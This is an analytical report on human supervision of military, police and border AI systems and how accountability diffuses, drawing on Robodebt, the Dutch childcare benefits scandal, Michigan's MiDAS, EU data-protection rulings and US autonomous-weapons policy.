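# Human supervision of military and security AI and the diffusion of accountability

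## Systems, supervisors and the meaning of accountability

Human supervision of AI in armed forces, police forces and border agencies means putting a person, here called the supervisor, in charge of a system that finds, ranks or attacks targets. The supervisor may approve each strike, check a face match before an arrest, or watch a weapon and switch it off if something goes wrong. The institutions that buy these systems say that the supervisor remains responsible for what happens. Whether that is true depends partly on the system and partly on what "responsible" means, because the word has several meanings that official statements tend not to distinguish.

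### What the systems do and where the human sits

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than modern AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships since the 1970s, tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and fires at those that fit the criteria its operator has set.

Governments have argued for more than a decade about where this category ends, mostly in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. In the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft it has since replaced, the category covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in, even if an operator had set the target's parameters. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained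 before the group adopted its final text in September 2026 that the test is what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. The people planning an attack, he said, may pick out a particular formation themselves, or they may name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which members to hit. A weapon working from a class of targets stays in the category.

Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the treaty's 128 member states had accepted the text as a non-binding document. Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that in November 2026 the states gave themselves two years to "develop" a pact, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and left open whether it will contain binding rules.

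A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a human. Military targeting software might combine satellite images, intercepted calls and a database of known sites, then show an officer a list of proposed targets. The United States military's Maven Smart System is one example. Police and border agencies use similar software to screen people. A camera at a station entrance compares each passing face with a watchlist and alerts an officer when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. At an airport, a program scores passengers' booking records and flags some passengers for questioning. The officer who gets the alert decides whether to stop the traveller.

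A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the supervisor is distracted or their radio fails, the attack goes ahead only in the second case. Guns that defend ships against missiles cannot wait for approval, because the missile would arrive first. The phrases describe how a unit uses a weapon at a given moment, so a gun with an automatic mode can have a human in the loop in the morning and on the loop in the afternoon. Under the chair's capability test, the gun would presumably count as autonomous in both modes.

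A decision-support system keeps a human in the loop by definition, but this does not settle the question of control, although people often assume it does. Suppose software scans 10,000 buildings and proposes 100 of them as enemy positions, and an officer reviews all 100 and approves 80. The officer makes the final decision on every strike, but the software alone rules out the other 9,900 buildings. It also determines which 100 the officer reviews, in what order and with which images. In an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than five minutes for each. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes a thorough check even less likely. If the screen omits the one image that shows a building has changed hands, careful study of the screen will not reveal the mistake.

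### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the spring of 2026, states agreed on at least one thing about responsibility for these weapons. That March's draft included a statement that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). The statement leaves responsibility with people, but it does not specify which people or in what sense they are responsible.

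In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a drunken sea captain to show how much the senses of "responsibility" differ, and Deborah Johnson analyses it in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. A court held him responsible and made him liable. Johnson then adds blameworthiness, which she builds from the other senses. In her account, people typically deserve blame when they could understand and control their behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm.

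The four senses of responsibility that matter most for a supervisor of military or security AI are having the task, having caused the result, deserving blame, and being legally liable. Sanity and self-control also matter, but as conditions of blame. Any of the four can be present without the others. A driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the accident but deserves no blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. An operator may have the task of vetoing bad strikes but bear no blame for one the system carried out while the link to the veto switch was down.

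When an official says "the operator remains responsible", this usually establishes only that the operator has the task, and blaming the operator requires further facts. In Thompson (2014), *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the usual conditions for blame: the person's act or omission must be among the causes of the outcome, and the person must not have acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson thinks that organisations produce certain faults so regularly that any competent official should expect them, so an executive cannot escape blame by pleading that nobody could have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake. By the same reasoning, a commander can be to blame for a fatal misclassification by an AI system without having predicted that exact error, if misclassifications of that general kind were a known hazard and the commander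 took no reasonable precaution against them.

### Accountability as a relation

Someone can be responsible in all four senses without being accountable, because accountability concerns having to answer for one's conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a deliberately narrow definition, which this report uses from here on. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an inspector or a superior officer, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

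Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that commonly passes for accountability. A ministry that publishes a report on civilian casualties is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body can question it about the report and judge its conduct. Some scholars would require only explanation and judgement. Bovens also includes consequences, because the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from volunteering information. The penalty need only be possible, and the body that judges need not impose it. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot force an agency to do anything, but can report it to a parliament that can.

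The definition also separates accountability from control. Control includes everything that directs conduct beforehand, such as orders, budgets and rules, while accountability in this sense comes after the fact. A human in the loop is a form of control and does not create a forum. An army could put a careful officer in front of every targeting screen without anybody asking those officers to explain a strike.

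Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. They apply different standards and ask for different information. After a strike on the wrong building, a court would ask whether the attack broke the law, an inspector might ask whether the unit followed procedure, and a legislature might ask why the government bought the system. An officer may satisfy the inspector and still have to face the court. Most people in a chain of command are both actor and forum, since they answer to their superiors and question their subordinates.

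### The problem of many hands

A forum has to know whom to call to account. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it becomes "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for political outcomes". He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, because both distort what responsibility means. He thought it better to ask what each person caused and did willingly.

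Bovens considers the same options from the forum's side, and each has a drawback. A forum can pursue the organisation as a body, which saves it from having to identify individuals, though by his account most European countries in 2007 gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution. It can call the head of the organisation to account and leave the head to deal with subordinates. It can hold every member answerable for everything, which treats the clerk who compiled the statistics the same as the person who gave the order. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which is fairest but demands the most evidence.

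Accountability forums often do not try to identify the individuals at fault. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 decided against assigning individual blame in its 567-page report. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the decision did serious harm, and not only to justice. The report recorded failures to share information and pool analysis but did not identify who was responsible for them, so anyone trying to redesign the jobs involved had little to work from. Thompson also criticises the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" after a disaster, because in political organisations it seldom hurts the leader much and often ends the search for anyone else at fault.

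Thompson's own remedy is to appoint particular people, before the next failure, to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that it will be clear whom to blame if they neglect the job. He admits that this involves still more people, but their duties are defined. He also concedes that the harm may be greater than the sum of the individuals' wrongdoing.

### Diffusion, gap and misplaced blame

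When many people and a machine contribute to a harm, accountability can fail in several ways that are hard to tell apart from outside. An invented case helps to distinguish them. A bakery occupies a building that a militia used as a fuel depot until two years ago. A clerk maintains the army's database of known sites. An engineer at a contractor builds the software that turns the database and drone images into a ranked list of targets. An analyst reviews the list, a military lawyer checks whether the proposed bombing is legal, and a commander orders the bombing, which kills six people.

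Suppose that all five were a little careless. The clerk skipped a yearly update, and the engineer left the date of the last check off the screen. The analyst looked at one image, though the manual required two. The lawyer took the analyst's word, and the commander asked no questions. Investigators write that verification procedures broke down, recommend more training, and call nobody to explain. This is diffusion of accountability, in which many people contribute to a harm and, because there are many, none has to answer for it. Each of the five is still partly to blame, and a determined forum could hold them to account.

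Suppose instead that all five did careful work. The database was current and the software had passed sensible tests, but some combination of oven heat and delivery vans matched the pattern of a fuel depot, which no competent person would have expected and no reasonable check would have exposed. Six people are dead and blame seems called for, but nobody meets the conditions for it. This is a responsibility gap, though philosophers disagree about whether AI really creates such gaps. Braham and van Hees make nearly the same distinction in general terms. They speak of a responsibility void when no individual can be said to be responsible for an outcome, and of fragmented responsibility when at least some of those responsible are responsible for different features of it. Their distinction concerns who is responsible, while diffusion also involves nobody having called the responsible people to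 account.

A claimed gap in blame deserves suspicion because it is the most comfortable finding for everyone involved. On Thompson's reading of ignorance, if a commander knew that the software often misread unfamiliar buildings and still used it in an unfamiliar town without further checks, the case would be one of diffusion rather than a gap. Even a real gap in blame leaves the other senses of responsibility in place. The state can still pay the families, and a forum can still require all five to explain what they did.

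In a third version, the analyst had forty seconds for each target, could not see how old the record was, and had no authority to delay a strike. A disciplinary board hears the analyst, finds negligence and imposes a demotion. The case satisfies Bovens's definition because it includes explanation, judgement and consequences, but the blame is misplaced because the board has judged the wrong person, or the least important one. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who is blamed for a system that he or she barely controlled. The outcome is unjust to the analyst, and once the case is closed, the engineer and the commander may never have to explain anything.

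The distinction matters in practice because the remedies conflict. Diffusion calls for a more persistent inquiry and for duties assigned by name. In a genuine gap, persistence is useless or harmful, because a forum determined to find a culprit will eventually blame someone like the analyst. The remaining choice is whether to compensate without fault or stop using the system. Misplaced blame requires the forum to establish what the accused person was able to do before it examines what they did.

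Three questions therefore apply to any of these systems, ideally before anyone switches it on. The first is who is named as accountable. A job title is enough if one identifiable person holds the job at the time of the decision, but a reference to "the chain of command" is not. The second is whether that person could decide, which requires the relevant information, enough time to use it, and the authority and technical means to refuse. The third is to whom the person answers. There must be a forum that can obtain the records, ask questions, pass judgement and trigger consequences, and its independence from the people who chose the system should be checked separately.

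## What happened to accountability in public-sector scoring

Courts and inquiries have examined several large failures of algorithmic scoring, in which a public body uses a computed score or automated match to decide whom to investigate, charge or refuse. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people for money. Because investigators could compel documents and testimony, it is possible to trace in some detail who relied on whom, and what happened to those people afterwards.

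### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It involved no machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and it demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

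This calculation works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation wrongly attributes $1,000 of hidden income to each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It makes the same error for anyone with a similar working pattern, and irregular work is common among people who need benefits.

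Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually contacted the recipient and sought information from third parties, and they averaged the recipient's income only if a thorough search had turned up too little. Under Robodebt, the department averaged the income of anyone who did not respond, without an officer searching first. Two of the officials who developed the scheme told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they saw no difference in principle between the old and new practices, and the Commission believed them. But the difference was large in practice, because the officer's search had been the only step likely to reveal that the average was wrong.

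The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 450,000. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, according to The Daily Aus's *‘Crude and cruel’*. The commission's head, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been others.

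By the end of 2016 the press was criticising the scheme heavily, and Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme was running. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a forum in Bovens's sense, investigated the scheme and concluded in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The department resumed the scheme and ran it until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

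The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on false information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The royal commission had earlier found that she failed to mention legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The Anti-Corruption Commission also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled officials in Wilson's department in 2015 by telling them that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then removed the reference to averaging from the document that ministers would consider.

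#### Whether the minister should have asked

The two inquiries disagreed about Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The royal commission noted that he had learned from an early paper that the plan depended on averaging and needed a change in the law. It reasoned that he should have asked why the final version didn't mention that need, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

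The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this. Ministers treated the final document as a guarantee from the heads of both departments that all issues had been identified and resolved. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio in that budget. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, working mainly from summaries written by the Department of Finance. Even if Morrison had asked, the Commission thought, officials would probably have told him that they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could hardly have been faulted for accepting that answer.

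The Commission accepted that a minister is responsible to Cabinet for a department's failings regardless of personal fault, and denied only that Morrison was personally to blame. Its reasoning is plausible for one minister in a busy budget season. But it also implies, uncomfortably, that the more proposals a committee has to approve, and the less time it has for each, the harder it becomes to blame any member for approving a bad one. Morrison himself blamed the departments, saying in a statement reported by the news agency AAP that their "advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong".

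#### Who was punished and who paid

The Australian Public Service Commissioner, who oversees the conduct of civil servants, found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Two former agency heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, a national welfare organisation. The Commissioner could not sanction them because both had left the public service. He did name them, which he described to Information Age as "extremely unusual", but left the other ten anonymous.

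The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in 2023, but the NACC at first declined to investigate. It said that significant new evidence was unlikely and that it could neither impose a sanction nor grant a remedy (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). An independent inspector then found that the head of the NACC had not fully removed himself from that decision and had committed "officer misconduct" (The Conversation, *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*). The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner.

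The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired by then, and none against the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Key admissions came from witnesses questioned under compulsion, so they are inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Forcing people to explain their conduct may therefore make it harder to punish them for it.

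The state paid the compensation. A first class action settled in 2021 for A$112 million. The claimants' lawyers reopened it because the royal commission had since obtained important evidence that they had not seen when they settled, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, which the government had agreed to without admitting liability. The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people from whom the government had recovered money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, while individually assessed claims wait until mid-2028. In approving the settlement, Justice Jonathan Beach criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions,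 The New Daily reported.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data, though the model caused only part of the harm. The authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how, from 2013, a risk-classification model scored applications between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

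The official who received a flagged application could not see why it had scored highly, which left very little to review. If an official knows that a missing invoice raised the score, they can look for the invoice. With only a high score, they are led to suspect the family without knowing what to check, and any small irregularity can then seem to confirm the score.

People chose, and other people upheld, a legal interpretation that made small irregularities ruinous. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. Fraud teams also pursued parents as a group because they had used a particular childminding agency, and they did not need a score to do so. Making the model perfectly accurate would not have ended either practice.

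The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. By then parents had lost case after case, and the court that should have corrected the authority had given it reasons to continue. The practice ended through the work of a lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and a few members of parliament. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, had warned in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Parliament did not see her memo until 2020.

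A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, the tax authority, the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law. The estimate at the time was about 26,000 affected parents, and the state has since recognised well over 30,000 victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and claims for further damage were still being settled in 2025.

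The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and formed a new government a year later, which fits Thompson's complaint that political leaders seldom suffer much for taking responsibility. Also in January 2021, prosecutors declined the finance ministry's request to look into possible discrimination and unlawful demands for money by the tax authority, because the authority shares the state's immunity from prosecution and they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the unlawful processing, so the payment went from one public body to another.

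### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors had helped build. The software compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. Some mismatches arose because the system, using the same kind of arithmetic as Robodebt, could spread a claimant's quarterly earnings across weeks the claimant had not worked.

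When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system issued a finding of fraud with no official involved. Michigan then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. A discrepancy between two records is at most a reason to look for an error, because it cannot establish the intent that fraud requires.

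The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued, and later reviewed its old cases. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The system had made 40,195 findings alone, of which 85 per cent were wrong, and a person had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. In total, the agency made about 44,000 false findings of fraud in less than two years.

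The state moved the agency's director to another post in 2017, and the legislature restricted automatic fraud findings. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed claimants to proceed against several officials personally, ruling that the right to notice and a hearing was clearly established. No judgment against those officials followed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Michigan settled that case for $20 million.

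### How accountability dispersed, and whether it stayed dispersed

In all three places, people treated somebody else's work as the check on their own. The Australian ministers relied on a document that officials had signed, and the policy department relied on what the delivery department told it about averaging. Michigan's agency treated a mismatch between databases as evidence of intent. Dutch reviewers started from a score that they could not question. Most of this reliance was reasonable at each step, since ministers can't recalculate benefits and clerks can't audit models, but when everyone assumes that somebody earlier has checked, it may be that nobody has.

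The agencies also moved the burden of proof to the people they had scored. Robodebt recipients had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights, sometimes as far back as 2010. Dutch parents had to document every payment, and claimants in Michigan had to answer a message that many never saw. This was unfair to the recipients, which is the usual criticism, but it also damaged accountability inside the agency. A superior or a court can ask an official who investigates and finds an overpayment what the finding was based on, but no official has made a finding when the debt arises because someone failed to reply. The agency's records then show that the person did not respond and contain no sign that the agency made a mistake.

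The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* drew on 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents, and it attributed particular decisions to particular people, so accountability did not stay completely dispersed. This is strong evidence that Robodebt was a case of diffusion and not a responsibility gap. A forum with enough power and patience could identify the people who could have prevented the harm, several of whom had been warned.

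Withnell and Wilson were found corrupt for deceiving other officials, not for averaging people's incomes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with the royal commission that there had been "serious maladministration", but maladministration often falls outside the legal definition of corruption. Justice Bernard Murphy had met the same difficulty when he approved the first settlement in 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was harder to prove they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. A forum that looks for dishonesty will therefore tend to miss the larger number of people who were careless, hurried or incurious, and who did much of the damage in these cases.

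Delay also made officials harder to punish. The corruption findings on Robodebt came eleven years after the Cabinet approved the scheme, and the most senior people had left before anyone could discipline them. The Netherlands had a collective resignation without individual penalties, and Michigan had a transfer and a payment. In every case, compensation came from public funds. A state can compensate people for a harm more easily than it can make an official answer for it, so compensation is not proof of accountability.

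### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a person to review every score, an obvious response to these failures, can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies from several countries that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, including the European Union's data protection law and Canada's directive on automated decision-making. Some prohibit fully automated decisions. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, or call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official understands the system and has authority to overrule it. The EU's AI Act, adopted after the paper was written, also includes an oversight requirement.

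Green cites experiments suggesting that people who work with algorithmic advice are poor at noticing when it is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. If so, a policy that relies on the reviewer to catch errors offers false protection. He argues that an agency can still adopt a tool that would be unacceptable if the tool operated alone, because a person formally makes the decision. The vendor can say that its product only assists. When someone is harmed, attention turns to the front-line official who failed to intervene, and away from the people who chose the tool and designed the job.

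He would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification. If the agency could not supply the evidence, it could not use the algorithm.

The three scandals support Green's argument unevenly. The Dutch reviewer, who was given a high score but no reasons for it, is close to the reviewer Green describes. Robodebt and MiDAS did most of their damage where no reviewer checked the calculation before the demand was sent, so they can hardly show that reviewers gave false comfort. Front-line staff did not take most of the blame either. Ministers and senior officials were publicly criticized, and almost nobody was formally penalized. These cases therefore do not confirm Green's prediction about blame, though it may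 still hold where an official's name is attached to each decision.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a weak safeguard is better than none, and their best evidence is Michigan's own figures. Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as those the system made alone. This does not prove that human involvement reduced the errors, because cases were not assigned at random and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Robodebt also suggests that human involvement helps. Officers who made telephone calls before averaging income had a chance of discovering the truth, and the scheme lost that chance when it removed them.

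Green could accept all of this. An error rate of 44 per cent is appalling for findings of fraud, and an agency that had to prove in advance that its oversight worked could not have launched a system with that rate. The officers before Robodebt also gathered new evidence, which is different from approving a score. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to correct errors, slow a process down, treat someone with dignity or absorb liability, and that a rule that does not specify the purpose is likely to achieve none of these well.

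A harder objection is that Green's burden of proof falls mainly on the new system. Officials without algorithms also make mistakes, discriminate and lose files, and few agencies can show that their old procedures worked. Applied strictly, his test could keep a worse method in place because nobody ever had to justify it. A sensible version would compare the proposed pairing of person and algorithm with what the agency does now, on the same cases. This is more demanding than adding a reviewer, and it would probably have stopped all three schemes in the form they took.

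### When the score is the decision

Green criticises several rules, including Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

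The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let two organisations each claim that the article does not apply to them when one computes a score and a person at the other makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret, adding that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

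The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculation that largely determines what happens next, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the company that did.

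This is important for accountability because it extends beyond the official at the end of the process to whoever produced the result the official relies on. The person affected can then question someone who has the information. In a second case, C-203/22, the Court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must describe, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a claim of trade secrecy does not automatically defeat the request.

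It is less clear how far the ruling would have helped in the three scandals. MiDAS did not require such an interpretation, because the software issued the findings itself. Robodebt's automatic demands would also have fallen within the ordinary meaning of Article 22 if Australia had had such a law. The Dutch model is harder to judge, because its score sent a family's file to an official, who then examined documents and could in principle have found nothing wrong. To establish whether officials drew strongly on the score, an agency would need to know how often they cleared people the model had flagged. If they almost never did, the presence of a reviewer should count for little.

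The judgment also leaves governments considerable discretion. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and the Court did not say what share of cases must follow the score before reliance on it counts as strong. The GDPR does not cover national security, defence or police work against crime, which has a separate directive.

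## Who is assigned responsibility before a military system is used

In the scoring scandals, officials relied on checks that nobody had carried out. Armed forces try to avoid this by assigning the checks beforehand. Before a weapon with autonomous functions reaches a unit, people must design and test it, judge whether it is legal, and approve it. A commander then decides where to use it, and an operator switches it on. Directives, contracts and a few international texts set out these duties, which largely determine what a court or an inspector can reasonably ask each person after a failure.

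A hypothetical example helps show what the rules require. An army buys a drone that circles over an area for two hours, searches for enemy air-defence radars and dives on any it finds, without human approval. It destroys a civilian weather radar mounted on a truck and kills two technicians.

### The American directive and its overdue revision

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is one of the more detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that its core stayed the same. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

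A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who sends the drone over a particular valley on a particular afternoon may therefore have exercised enough judgement even if nobody ever looked at the truck.

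Letting the required level of human supervision vary is defensible, because a single fixed level would either forbid ship defences that must fire within seconds or permit far too much elsewhere. But unless someone recorded the appropriate level for a particular drone before its launch, an investigator has little to judge the commander's conduct against afterwards.

The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only recommends targets. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, but generally exempts them from its most senior level of review. Much therefore depends on how officials classify a weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need updating.

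On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to work from. If the department has changed the directive without publishing the new text, a 2023 statute requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain why.

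The organisation that will apply the directive is also changing, so a record of who holds each duty today will probably need revising. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

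### Designers, suppliers and the contract between them and the state

Under the directive, the drone's designers must give it an interface that trained operators can readily understand. They must also ensure that it finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or requests further instructions. A separate Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers code that developers write with AI help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the developers remain fully accountable for this code, that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. After the strike on the weather radar, an investigator could therefore ask the designers why the drone could not distinguish the two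 kinds of radar, whether they knew about the problem, and whom they told.

A private supplier's responsibilities are set mainly by its contract. The supplier usually promises a product that meets a specification, with the agreed tests and documents, and the state is responsible for how it uses the product. Suppliers of general-purpose AI have complicated this division by attaching conditions of use. A company that sells a language model for office work may not want it used in a weapon, and may know better than the customer how unreliable it would be there.

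Early in 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on their military use, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might endanger the department's systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. By late October the company had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Such a request normally follows a loss before a smaller panel of judges, so the designation was probably still in force then.

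A restriction in a contract gives somebody outside the chain of command, who doesn't depend on a commander for promotion, the power to refuse before anyone is hurt. But a company's executives do not answer to a legislature for the conduct of a war. If they withdrew a system in the middle of an operation, they would be making a military decision that no public forum could easily question them about. A limit that both parties accept before signing is less open to this objection than a supplier's continuing power to shut the system off.

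The June memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). When something goes wrong, a supplier that can neither restrict nor stop the use of its product has a good argument that the use was the state's decision. The supplier can still fairly be asked whether the product met the specification and whether it disclosed the faults it knew about. Whether a court could hold the supplier liable is a separate question.

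Disclosure is harder when the supplier has bought the AI from another company. The Vanguard USA also describes contract templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 to check language models for political neutrality. In the templates, the department acknowledges that what a contractor can reveal depends on its place in the software supply chain and its relationship with the model's developer. The templates deal with neutrality rather than targeting, and the rules behind them exempt national security systems, but a company that builds drones around a purchased recognition model will face the same problem. If the army wants to know later what data the model was trained on, it has to secure that information when it signs the contract.

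### Testers, and what the acquisition rules tell them

The directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive adversary, and testers must repeat them when the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive contains no specific protocols for testing AI. An investigator could ask the drone's testers whether they had included civilian radars and, if not, whether their report warned of the omission. The testers would not be accountable for the choice of valley.

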